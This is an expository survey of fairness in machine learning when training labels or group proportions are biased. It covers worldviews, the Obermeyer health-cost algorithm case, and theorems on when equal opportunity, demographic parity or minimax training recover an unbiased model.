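### One dataset, two explanations

Suppose an employer wants to hire qualified people from two groups of equal size. Half of each group passes a skills test. The employer's records of past applicants come from managers' ratings. They label as qualified everyone in group a who passed, only 40 percent of those in group b who passed, and nobody who failed. The model can use both the test result and the group.

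Out of 100 people in group b, 50 passed, and the records list 20 of those 50 as qualified. If the model accepts the 50, it makes 30 errors according to the records, and if it rejects them, it makes 20. The most accurate rule therefore rejects everyone in group b. In group a, accepting everyone who passed gives no errors. Each group has its best possible rule, so this is the minimax model, with recorded error rates of 0 for group a and 0.20 for group b.

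The most accurate parity model accepts everyone in both groups who passed. Its recorded error is 0 for one group and 0.30 for the other, so it looks worse for the worst-served group.

Now suppose the managers were biased. Everyone who passed was in fact qualified, and the managers wrongly marked 60 percent of group b's qualified members as unqualified. The parity model then makes no errors, while the minimax model misclassifies half of group b.

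But if the managers were right and the skills test is less predictive in group b, parity raises group b's true error from 0.20 to 0.30 without lowering group a's.

| Model | Acceptance rates (a, b) | Errors on the records (a, b) | True errors if the records are wrong (a, b) | True errors if the records are right (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 50%, 0% | 0, 0.20 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.20 |
| Most accurate parity model | 50%, 50% | 0, 0.30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.30 |
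| Parity model with the lowest worst-group error on the records | 25%, 25% | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The employer can't determine from the data alone which explanation is true. Under both, the same share of each group passes, and the records list the same share of those who pass as qualified. Every accuracy figure and fairness metric computed from the records is therefore the same, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help. The employer needs outside information. For example, it could hire a random sample of the people in group b who passed and have their work assessed by people who don't know their group.

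The last row of the table shows that parity doesn't correct the labels by itself. The parity model with the lowest worst-group error on the records accepts only half of the people who passed in each group. Its true error is 0.25 in both groups, even if everyone who passed is qualified. Parity leads to the right model here only if the employer chooses the parity model with the highest average accuracy.

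The result also depends on the loss. The minimax model rejects all of group b because the error rate counts both kinds of mistake equally. If the loss weights rejecting a qualified person more than 1.5 times as heavily as accepting an unqualified one, the best rule for group b according to the records is to accept everyone who passed, and the minimax model satisfies parity. Even if the records are right, the original minimax model rejects all 20 qualified people in every 100 members of group b. Parity doesn't lower either group's error rate in that case, but it helps those 20 people.

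The minimax model also needs information about who belongs to group b. Without it, unconstrained training would accept everyone who passed, because 70 percent of all the people who passed are recorded as qualified. Jones and Glocker created a similar bias in medical images by relabelling a random 25 percent of one group's positive cases as negative, then tested the models on the original labels. They found no significant loss of accuracy in the datasets with low group separability (an AUC below 0.9).

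### Worldviews

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proposed a way to state such assumptions openly. They distinguish the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision maker cares about, from the observed space, which holds the available measurements, and from a third space, which holds the decisions. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone judging whether a decision is fair has to assume how that space relates to the measurements. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption a worldview.

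"What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) is the assumption that the construct and observed spaces are essentially the same. "We're all equal" (WAE) is the assumption that the groups do not differ in the construct space. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains that, under WAE, differences between groups in the data come from distortion in the measurements, known as structural bias.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, turned these ideas into exact conditions. Let Y′ be the true quality and Y the recorded label. For two groups and a yes-or-no quality, the worldviews are:

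WAE: P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y′ = 1 | A = b)

WYSIWYG: Y′ = Y

They say that a model amplifies disparity when its decisions differ more between groups than the true quality does:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b)|

In their terms, a worldview motivates a fairness criterion if every model that meets the criterion avoids amplification and every perfectly accurate model meets the criterion. They prove that WAE motivates demographic parity and WYSIWYG motivates equalized odds.

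Assuming the wrong worldview affects the two criteria differently. If WAE is false, parity lowers accuracy. Under parity, the average of the two groups' accuracies is at most 1 minus half the gap between their true base rates, which is Zhao and Gordon's bound with true labels in place of recorded ones. If the employer's records are right, the true gap is 30 percentage points, so the limit is 85 percent. The most accurate parity model reaches this limit, with accuracies of 100 and 70 percent.

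If WYSIWYG is false, equalized odds no longer prevents amplification. The employer could satisfy equalized odds on the records by accepting everyone who passed, plus 37.5 percent of the people in group a who failed, which would accept about 69 percent of group a and 50 percent of the other group. If the managers were biased, the groups are equally qualified, and this model favours group a for no good reason.

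A model can minimize worst-group error and still amplify disparity between groups. The minimax model has a 50-point gap in acceptance rates, so it amplifies disparity even if the records are right and the true gap is 30 points.

The link between WAE and parity holds only for perfectly accurate models. Parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal, as in the earlier example of the bank whose files were informative for only one group.

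Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely to hold exactly, so they add hybrids in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The test for each hybrid allows a decision gap of up to α times the recorded gap. If half of the employer's 30-point gap is real, the test allows 15 points. Requiring full parity would then limit average accuracy to 92.5 percent, while allowing the full 30 points could permit a model that amplifies disparity. The employer has to choose α and can't determine it from the records.

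*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes another worldview, in which groups have equal potential but unfair treatment, or "life bias", has led to real differences in what their members can now do. The employer's records could then be accurate, and in that case parity would raise group b's error. Someone might still support parity to counteract the earlier treatment, and measuring error could not prove them wrong. Yeom and Tschantz likewise accept that it may be fair to amplify some disparities in favour of an oppressed group.

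The law may limit that choice. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

### Three aims and "no fair lunch"

The three research paradigms that Jones and colleagues distinguish would lead to these choices for the employer:

| Paradigm | What counts as success | Choice in the example |
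|---|---|---|
| Enforcing group parity | Equal rates across groups, such as equal acceptance rates | Parity model |
| Maximising each group's performance on data like the training data | Low error on the recorded labels | Minimax model |
| Generalising to an unbiased distribution | Low error on the true labels | Parity model if the records are wrong, minimax model if they are right |

The minimax framework of Martinez and colleagues belongs to the second row because it assumes trustworthy labels. Jones and colleagues argue that much of the confusion in the field comes from moving methods between paradigms without saying so. For example, researchers developed fair representation learning to enforce demographic parity and later applied it to the other two aims, with mixed results.

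The third paradigm seems to fit the employer's problem best, but is also the hardest to put into practice. A proper evaluation needs biased training data and unbiased test data. Developers rarely know all the biases in their data, and as Jones and colleagues point out, a developer with an unbiased dataset could simply train on it. Researchers therefore generate synthetic data with known biases or add biases to real data, and neither approach is likely to reproduce the complexity of real bias.

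Jones and colleagues' *No Fair Lunch* makes a general argument that applies to the employer's problem. It argues that for any training dataset, one can construct causal models that fit the data equally well but have opposite implications for whether a given fairness metric is appropriate. Every fairness metric therefore depends on causal assumptions about where the data came from. It also depends on ethical assumptions about which links between group and label a model should preserve.

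As a rough guide to whether a link is legitimate, *No Fair Lunch* suggests asking whether it would still exist in an unbiased setting. On this view, fairness metrics that conflict often assume different versions of the unbiased data. The paper recommends demographic parity when links are unfair. If all the links are legitimate, the target distribution matches the training distribution, and the paper favours metrics such as equal opportunity.

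Recommending parity, though, also assumes that removing an unfair link leaves the groups with equal base rates, which may not be true. If the groups really differ and the records understate the difference, parity moves decisions further from the truth.

The argument concerns what a dataset can show without outside knowledge, so it doesn't make the problem hopeless. *No Fair Lunch* allows that standard tools may be possible in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear. Kusner and Loftus make a similar point in a 2020 *Nature* comment, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They recommend experiments, such as showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group, but warn that these can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are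 as easy to vary as a name. They also recommend using expert knowledge and checking how much the conclusions change under different assumptions about unobserved factors.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known documented case of label bias, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. It was typical of tools applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The programmes were meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs.

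The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when measured against costs, which averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients among those with the highest 5 percent of risk scores. But it looked unfair when measured against health, because Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

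The two results are compatible because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a difference of $1,801 per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would not have changed its predictions.

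The hospital's records contained other measures of the quality that mattered, which the imaginary employer lacked. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with laboratory results and blood pressure as well as diagnoses. These additional measures made the finding more secure, because a count of diagnoses could itself understate illness in people who see doctors less often. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

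Next, they trained three new models that differed only in the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for the model trained on chronic conditions. A developer who judged the models by how well they predicted costs would therefore have preferred the more biased one.

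Minimax training on the cost label wouldn't have solved the problem, since it can only reduce errors in predicting costs. Demographic parity would have made the problem worse. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm selected automatically but 11.9 percent of the sample, so equal selection rates would have lowered their share of those selected to about 12 percent. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

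Neither worldview fits this case. WYSIWYG fails because costs misrepresent health, and WAE fails because Black patients in the sample were sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. The hybrids don't fit well either, because they assume that the recorded gap is at least as large as the real one, whereas here Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions but only 12 percent higher costs.

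According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. To remedy it, the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a better label that combined predicted costs with predicted health.

### Reading results group by group

Developers often check fairness by comparing a model's performance across groups, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Pfohl and colleagues show that these comparisons can mislead even when the labels are correct and the data represent the population well. Even the best possible model will generally perform better for some groups than others because the groups' data differ.

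Suppose a bank's applicants have either clear files or borderline ones. In both groups, applicants with clear files repay 95 percent of the time, and those with borderline files repay half the time. Borderline files make up 20 percent of group a and 60 percent of group b. The best model is wrong about 14 percent of group a and 32 percent of group b, even though it treats identical files identically and no model could do better for either group. This is more of a problem for risk parity than for minimax fairness, which allows such gaps.

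To interpret such gaps, Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating causal assumptions explicitly and adding two kinds of checks. The first is a test of conditional independence, for example whether the group still helps to predict the label once the inputs are known. The second is a controlled evaluation. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group on some variable, such as the inputs, the label or the model's score, and then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the bank's auditor reweights the whole population to match group b's mix of files, the error rate is 32 percent, the same as in group b, so the mix of files explains the whole gap.

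They tried this on Californian census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. In predicting income, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between groups. In predicting enrolment in public health insurance, they generally did not, and giving the model each person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

Unrepresentative data cause a more serious problem, and how serious depends on why people are missing:

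- If selection into the data depends only on the inputs or the group, the best model that uses both still predicts correctly for the full population.
- If selection depends only on the label, that model's probabilities are wrong, but people with the same score still have the same actual chance of a positive label in every group.
- If selection depends on the label together with the inputs or the group, even that can fail.

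In one of their simulations, people with positive labels had a 50 percent chance of entering the data if they were in one group and a 25 percent chance if they were in the other, while people with negative labels had an 80 percent chance in both. Someone with a true 50 percent probability of a positive label would then appear to have a probability of about 38 percent in the first group and 24 percent in the second. An auditor who had only the selected data would find these figures accurate. A minimax search would not detect the distortion either, because it would compute every group's risk from the same data.

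Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposed checks. If the label depends on the inputs in the same way in every group, any model that doesn't use group membership will pass a controlled evaluation that adjusts for the inputs, however inaccurate the model is. Under selection bias, the conditional independence tests may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened. Pfohl and colleagues also assume in their main analysis that the labels are unbiased and that predicting them accurately serves the fairness goal.

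The employer can't make that assumption. A conditional independence test would correctly show that group membership helps predict the recorded label once the test result is known, but it would show this whether or not the managers were biased. The probabilities behind the minimax model would also look accurate, because the model assigns a 40 percent chance of being qualified to everyone in group b who passed, and the records list exactly 40 percent of them as qualified. If the managers were biased, the true figure is 100 percent.

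## When a fairness constraint repairs biased training data

The employer with biased records could find the right hiring policy by choosing the most accurate model with equal acceptance rates. Blum and Stangl studied when a fairness constraint repairs biased data. A constraint can only worsen a model's fit to its training data, but if the data are wrong, a model that fits them less well may be better for the real population.

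This doesn't conflict with Proposition 4.8, the impossibility result of Jones and colleagues, because that result assumes that training and test data have the same distribution, while here the target distribution is different.

### Blum and Stangl's model of bias

The population has two groups, and group b makes up a share r of it. The target model is the most accurate model on the true data. It can use group membership, and it accepts the same share p of each group. Its predictions are wrong with probability η, which is below 1/2 and the same for everyone. A person it accepts therefore has a positive label with probability 1 − η, and a person it rejects has one with probability η.

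Under these assumptions, the base rates are equal, and the target model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and risk parity on the true data.

Bias then damages group b's records in two steps:

- **Under-representation.** Each person with a positive label stays in the data with probability β_pos, and each person with a negative label stays with probability β_neg.
- **Label bias.** Each remaining person with a positive label gets a negative one in the records with probability ν.

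Both steps treat all of group b's positives alike, whatever their inputs. The people recorded as positive are therefore a random sample of those who are truly positive, so a model's true positive rate is the same on the records as in reality. The target model passes the equal opportunity test even on badly damaged data. Training under equal opportunity recovers it unless another model that passes the test fits the records better.

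### When equal opportunity recovers the target model

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, restate Blum and Stangl's theorem as an exact condition. Equal opportunity recovers the target model if and only if both of these inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0

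The upper one, the acceptance condition, requires recorded positives to outnumber recorded negatives among the people the target model accepts. If it fails, a model that rejects everybody fits the records better than the target model. The lower one, the rejection condition, requires recorded negatives to outnumber recorded positives among the people the target model rejects. If it fails, a model that accepts everybody fits the records better. Both conditions pool the two groups, so clean records from group a can outweigh damaged ones from group b.

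Suppose 30,000 people in group a and 10,000 in group b apply for jobs, so r = 0.25. The labels are very noisy, with η = 0.45, and the flip rate ν is 0.05. If the target model accepts half of each group, it accepts 15,000 people in group a. Of these, 8,250 have positive labels and 6,750 have negative ones, a surplus of 1,500 positives.

It accepts 5,000 people in group b, 2,750 with positive labels and 2,250 with negative ones. If only 10 percent of the positives and 10 percent of the negatives stay in the data, the data contain about 261 positives and 239 negatives after the flips. Group b adds about 22 to the surplus, and the acceptance condition holds. If 10 percent of the positives but all of the negatives stay, the data contain about 261 positives and 2,264 negatives after the flips. The condition fails because group b's deficit of about 2,000 exceeds group a's surplus.

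The table adds a case between these two. Its second and third columns give the left-hand sides of the inequalities.

| Kept in group b (positives, negatives) | Acceptance condition | Rejection condition | Unconstrained training | Training under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 0.076 | 0.079 | Recovers the target model | Recovers the target model |
| 10%, 20% | 0.065 | 0.092 | Rejects all of group b | Recovers the target model |
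| 10%, 100% | −0.025 | 0.202 | Rejects all of group b | Rejects everybody |

Although 90 percent of group b's records are missing in the top row, the constraint isn't needed there because positives and negatives go missing at the same rate. In the middle row, unconstrained training rejects all of group b, which gives the group a true error of 50 percent. Equal opportunity lowers that to 45 percent, the lowest possible. With β_pos at 0.1, unconstrained training fails when more than 11 percent of the negatives stay in the data, while equal opportunity works up to about 78 percent.

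In the bottom row, the constraint raises group a's true error from 45 to 50 percent without reducing group b's, which stays at 50 percent.

Minimax training wouldn't repair the case in the middle row. The minimax Pareto model can use group membership, so with enough data it gives each group the rule that best fits that group's own records. For group b, that rule is to reject everyone.

If group b is small and the labels are not too noisy, equal opportunity recovers the target model however severe the bias is. Blum and Stangl give two ranges where this holds: r up to 1/4 with η below 1/3, and r up to 1/3 with η below 1/4. In these ranges, the constraint would work even if the managers had relabelled nearly all of group b's qualified members. The theorem assumes unlimited data, though. With bias that severe, a real dataset might contain too few recorded positives from group b to estimate a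 true positive rate.

### Why thresholds can undo the bias

Sharma and Deshpande's proof starts from what the bias does to predicted probabilities. Let s be the true probability that a person in group b with given inputs has a positive label, and let c = β_neg/β_pos. The probability on the biased data is:

s̃ = (1 − ν)s / [s + c(1 − s)]

This function always increases with s. The bias can make everyone in group b look less qualified, but it can't make a less qualified member of the group look better than a more qualified one.

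In the middle row of the table, the true probabilities in group b are 0.55 for people the target model accepts and 0.45 for those it rejects. The bias lowers them to 0.36 and 0.28. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) explains that the most accurate unconstrained model accepts people whose probability is at least 1/2. On the biased data, that model rejects everyone in group b. Any threshold between 0.28 and 0.36 would separate the people in group b correctly.

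The most accurate model under equal opportunity also uses a separate threshold for each group. A single number, the Lagrange multiplier, determines how far the constraint shifts these thresholds, raising one as it lowers the other. In this example, thresholds of 0.51 for group a and 0.31 for group b satisfy the constraint and reproduce the target model.

In the bottom row, the biased probabilities are 0.10 and 0.07. Their order is still correct, so a suitable threshold exists, but the constraint no longer leads to it. Lowering group b's threshold to 0.10 would raise group a's to 0.57, above the 0.55 that its best applicants have, and the model would reject everyone in group a too.

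This argument is more flexible than Blum and Stangl's, which modifies a fair model step by step until no change improves it. Sharma and Deshpande use it to extend the theorem in three directions:

- The amount of label noise may vary between people, as long as it never exceeds a limit below 1/2. The same two inequalities, with that limit in place of η, then guarantee recovery.
- The labels may follow any distribution if the target is a model that can abstain on uncertain cases. Equal opportunity then recovers its decisions on the cases where it doesn't abstain, provided that those decisions satisfy equal opportunity.
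- The developer may be limited to any set of models if the best one stays best under small distortions of the probabilities, up to some size ε. The rates at which positives and negatives stay in the data must then be nearly equal. With ε = 0.05, the theorem covers data that keep 10 percent of each, but not data that keep 10 percent of one and 20 percent of the other.

### Demographic parity recovers in fewer cases

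Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity is inadequate under both kinds of bias. In their counterexample, the labels are noiseless and the target model accepts half of each group, but the data lack half of group b's positives. For every 100 people in group b, the data include 25 of the 50 positives and all 50 negatives. The target model therefore accepts a third of group b's sample and half of group a's. This violates parity on the biased data, so training under parity can't choose the target model.

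If group a is larger, the most accurate parity model on these data accepts half of each group. In group b, it accepts all the qualified people and a quarter of the unqualified ones. Its true error there is 12.5 percent, whereas a model trained without the constraint would have made no errors.

For label bias alone, however, their conclusion is mistaken. Flipping labels doesn't change who is in the data, so it doesn't change any model's acceptance rates, and the target model still satisfies parity. With everyone present (β_pos = β_neg = 1), the acceptance condition for equal opportunity simplifies to:

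1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

The same inequality determines whether parity recovers the target model. In the example of the employer's biased managers, r = 0.5, η = 0 and ν = 0.6, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.6. This is why the most accurate parity model was the right one.

Sharma and Deshpande's Theorem 7 gives a general condition for demographic parity. It requires both:

β_pos(1 − η)[1 − 2η − 2r(ν − η)] + β_neg η[1 − 2η − 2r(1 − η)] > 0

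β_pos η[1 − 2r(1 − ν) − 2η(1 − r)] + β_neg(1 − η)[1 − 2η(1 − r)] > 0

They present it as necessary and sufficient, but the values in Blum and Stangl's counterexample satisfy both inequalities. This happens because the proof calculates acceptance rates and errors over the full population and takes only the label probabilities from the biased data. A developer can do this with a complete list of applicants, including their inputs and groups, even if labels are available only for a biased sample. A developer with only the biased sample can't, and parity then recovers the target model only if group b's positives and negatives go missing at the same rate.

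Even with the complete list, parity tolerates less bias than equal opportunity. With r = 0.25, η = 0.45, ν = 0.05 and β_pos = 0.1, parity works as long as no more than about 21 percent of the negatives stay in the data, compared with 78 percent for equal opportunity. The inequalities for equal opportunity include only the records that remain, so a group that has lost most of its records has little harmful influence on the model. Theorem 7 includes every member of group b, even those whose records are missing, and applies the distorted probabilities to all of them.

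### Equalized odds and reweighting

Equalized odds recovers the target model from under-representation under the same conditions as equal opportunity, because the remaining negatives are a random sample of the true ones. It fails under label bias. Suppose half of group b is qualified, the true labels are noiseless, and the records wrongly list a fifth of the qualified people as unqualified. For every 100 people in group b, the records then show 60 negatives, 10 of whom the target model accepts. The model's recorded false positive rate is 17 percent in group b and zero in group a, so it violates equalized odds. It still satisfies equal opportunity, which uses only recorded positives, because these are all genuine.

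Blum and Stangl also consider a method that puts no constraint on the model. The developer gives group b's recorded positives extra weight until positives make up the same share of group b as of group a, then trains normally. Suppose half of a group of 100 people are qualified, but the records miss half of those qualified people. The group then has 25 recorded positives and 75 recorded negatives, and giving each positive a weight of 3 restores the even split. Blum and Stangl describe this as making the training data satisfy demographic parity, which is different from requiring the model to satisfy it.

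Reweighting works against either kind of bias alone but can fail when they occur together. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group b are qualified. The data omit 400 of the 600 unqualified people and wrongly list 100 of the qualified people as unqualified. Of the 400 people left, 100 are recorded as qualified. That is 25 percent, the same as the true base rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But because half of the 200 qualified people are recorded as unqualified, accepting all 200 produces as many training errors as rejecting them all. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the target model.

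Ceccon and colleagues created under-representation by removing people from the disadvantaged group regardless of their label, and found that label bias harmed fairness much more. Even at a flip factor of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely gave better equal opportunity results than including it.

### What the repair assumes

The theorem depends heavily on the target model being fair. Suppose 10 percent of labels differ from the target model's predictions in both groups, but the model accepts half of group a and only a fifth of group b. Its true positive rate is 90 percent in group a and 69 percent in group b. The model violates equal opportunity even on unbiased data, so training with that constraint could never recover it.

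Labels with no noise other than the bias are an exception. The target model then accepts every qualified person, so its true positive rate is 100 percent in both groups, whatever their base rates. Equal opportunity can repair flipped labels in this case, whereas demographic parity would rule out the target model if the base rates differed. This is another reason to prefer equal opportunity when a developer suspects label bias but doesn't know whether the groups are equally qualified.

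Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic. They defend the assumption for some settings, such as offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. As the two explanations for the employer's records showed, a developer can't confirm such an assumption from the biased data.

The bias must also be unrelated to the inputs of group b's true positives. If managers had underrated only people from certain schools, the group's recorded positives would no longer be a random sample of its qualified members. A model that accepted every qualified person except those from these schools would have a higher true positive rate on the records than in reality. Sharma and Deshpande warn that such simple models of bias can't truthfully represent historical and social biases.

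### When the mix of groups is wrong

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) study training data in which groups appear in the wrong proportions. They describe each model by its risk profile, which lists its risk on each group and is the risk vector in the minimax Pareto framework. In this setting, every model has the same risk profile on the training and target distributions, and only the group shares differ. This rules out label bias, which would change the risks themselves.

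Suppose there are two groups, and let m be the majority's share of the target population. Unconstrained training gives the majority a risk of R_1 and the minority a higher risk of R_0. The best model with equal risks gives both groups R_F. Its average risk on the target is R_F whatever the mix, while the unconstrained model's average is mR_1 + (1 − m)R_0. Their Theorem 3.2 follows by comparing the two. Risk parity harms average performance on the target, or at best leaves it unchanged, when:

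m ≥ (R_0 − R_F) / (R_0 − R_1)

Suppose the unconstrained risks are 10 percent for the majority group in the training data and 30 percent for the other group, and the equal risk under the constraint is 22 percent. Enforcing risk parity then helps only if the training data's majority group makes up less than 40 percent of the target population.

This comparison leaves out the minimax model. For the bank that couldn't tell its two groups apart, described in the section on the minimax Pareto framework, unconstrained training gave risks of 0.187 for group a and 0.595 for the other group, and the only equal-risk prediction gave both groups 0.500. Risk parity would therefore beat unconstrained training on a target population with less than 23 percent of its members in group a. But the minimax model's risks were 0.360 and 0.480, both below 0.500, so it beats risk parity on every possible mix of the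 groups. Lemma 3.2 of Martinez and colleagues implies that whenever only the mix of groups changes, the minimax model does at least as well on the target as any equal-risk model from the same set.

Maity and colleagues compare risk parity only with unconstrained training. The simulation that accompanies their theorem enforces demographic parity instead of risk parity, so it doesn't test the theorem directly.

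Their Theorem 4.3 determines when a constraint recovers the best model for the target exactly. It covers risk parity and a broader family of criteria that includes equalized odds, for which the risk profile lists a separate risk for each combination of group and label. The theorem assumes that the set of achievable risk profiles is convex, which random choices between models can ensure, and that the target's best model satisfies the constraint. The condition is:

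Π_F(P* − P̃) − P* ∈ N_R(R*) + F^⊥

P* lists the share of each group, or of each combination of group and label, in the target data, and P̃ lists the same shares in the training data. R* is the risk profile of the best model for the target data, and F is the space of fair risk profiles. Π_F projects a vector onto F, and F^⊥ contains the directions perpendicular to F. The normal cone N_R(R*) describes the weights under which R* has the lowest average risk.

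The condition splits the error in the training shares into a part perpendicular to F and a part along F. The perpendicular part, however large, changes the average risk of every fair model by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The constraint can't correct the part along F, which does affect the ranking, so that part must be small enough for R* to remain the best fair choice.

Under risk parity, which requires all groups to have the same risk, any error in the groups' shares is perpendicular. The mix of groups can't affect the average risk, so training finds the lowest equal risk even from very unbalanced data. The assumption that is hard to satisfy is that the best model for the target population has equal group risks. If it does, it is also the minimax model by Lemma 3.1 of Martinez and colleagues, and minimax training on the same biased sample would also find it.

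For equalized odds, the error is perpendicular if each label's overall share is the same in the training and target data, even if the groups' shares among people with that label change by any amount. Removing only group b's positives changes the overall label shares, so Blum and Stangl's form of under-representation doesn't meet this simple requirement. Recovery then depends on the size of the remaining part of the error. The failed case with 10 percent of positives and all negatives shows that a constraint can do harm even when the target model is fair.

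Maity and colleagues tested equalized odds in a simulation with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Each combination of group and label was equally common in the target population, but one group was much rarer in the training data. With the constraint, accuracy on the target population stayed almost constant however rare that group was in training. Without it, accuracy fell to about 75 percent when each of the rare group's two combinations made up only 1 percent of the training data, because the model misclassified everyone in one of the four combinations.

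They also used the COMPAS reoffending data, with four groups defined by sex and by whether a defendant was white. They trained on the original mix, then tested on both that mix and a rebalanced one with equal shares for all four groups. Over 100 random splits, the average accuracies were:

| Dataset | Model | Rebalanced target | Original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 65.2% | 66.0% |
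| COMPAS | Baseline without an effective constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| Adult | Equalized odds | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Adult | Baseline without an effective constraint | 84.8% | 84.7% |

As the theory predicts, the constraint helps on the rebalanced target and lowers accuracy on data like the training data. The differences are small, at 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.4 points in each direction on Adult. Results on COMPAS varied by about one point between splits.

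These figures are average accuracies. An average over four equally large groups can rise by 1.8 points while accuracy falls for one of them, so the experiment doesn't show that equalized odds helped the worst-served group. The experiment also left the labels unchanged, so it tests recovery from a wrong mix of defendants but not from arrests that misrepresent who reoffended.

### Arbitrary corruption

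All the repairs so far rely on a regular pattern in the bias. In *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) studied what happens without one. In their model, an adversary who knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm can replace a randomly chosen share α of the training records with any data.

They prove that for any learning algorithm there are a set of models, a population and an adversary that cause both of the following, with probability at least 1/2. Compared with a better model in the set, the chosen model's error rate is higher by at least:

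min{ α/(1 − α), 2P_0P_1 }

and its gap in acceptance rates is larger by at least:

min{ α/[2P_0P_1(1 − α)], 1 }

P_0 and P_1 are the two groups' shares of the population. If the adversary controls 1 percent of the records and the minority makes up 5 percent of the population, the error rises by about one percentage point and the gap by about 11 points. If the minority makes up 1 percent, the gap rises by 51 points. More data of the same quality doesn't help. The proof constructs two populations that need different models, and the adversary makes their training data look identical.

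In another of Konstantinov and Lampert's constructions, the adversary leaves the model with the best possible accuracy but a large gap in acceptance rates, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. Similar results hold for equal opportunity, where the risk grows as positive members of one group become rarer. They note that even a small dataset known to be clean can help considerably.

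Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reached a less pessimistic result by allowing random predictions. With some probability, the model ignores its usual rule for a person and tosses a weighted coin, and the probability and the weight can differ by group. This lets the developer adjust a group's acceptance rate slightly instead of switching to a completely different model. They compare the resulting model's accuracy on clean data with that of the best fair model:

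| Criterion | Possible loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α at most |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α at most |
| Equalized odds | A constant amount, however small α is |
| Minimax fairness | A constant amount, however small α is |

Demographic parity is the most robust to arbitrary corruption, with a loss of the same order as that of unconstrained training. Minimax fairness is among the most vulnerable, because if a group makes up 1 percent of the population, an adversary who controls 1 percent of the records can add about as many false records to the group as there are real ones. This ranking differs from the one for Blum and Stangl's kinds of bias, where equal opportunity did best.

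The guarantee for parity covers only average accuracy, and a loss of one percentage point on average can mean a loss of 20 points for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. The model is also guaranteed to satisfy parity only on the corrupted data, not on clean data. With α at 1 percent, Blum and colleagues' bound allows corruption to shift the measured acceptance rate of a group that size by up to 17 points.

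### Noise in one group's inputs

A constraint can also fail because the inputs are less informative for one group. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example in which the labels are correct and half of each group is positive. The model can't see group membership. Its only input is a yes-or-no signal that always matches the label in group a but matches it with probability 1 − 2ε in group b.

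With ε = 0.1, the signal is right for 80 percent of group b. Following it gives error rates of 0 percent in group a and 20 percent in group b, or 10 percent on average if the groups are of equal size. But equalized odds requires people with the same label to have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. In group a, all negatives have a negative signal, while in group b a fifth of them have a positive one. Negatives in the two groups can have the same chance only if the model accepts people equally often after either signal. Its decisions then don't depend on the signal, which is its only input, so the error is 50 percent in both groups. This happens for any ε between 0 and 1/2, so even a slight difference in noise makes the best equalized-odds rule no better than chance.

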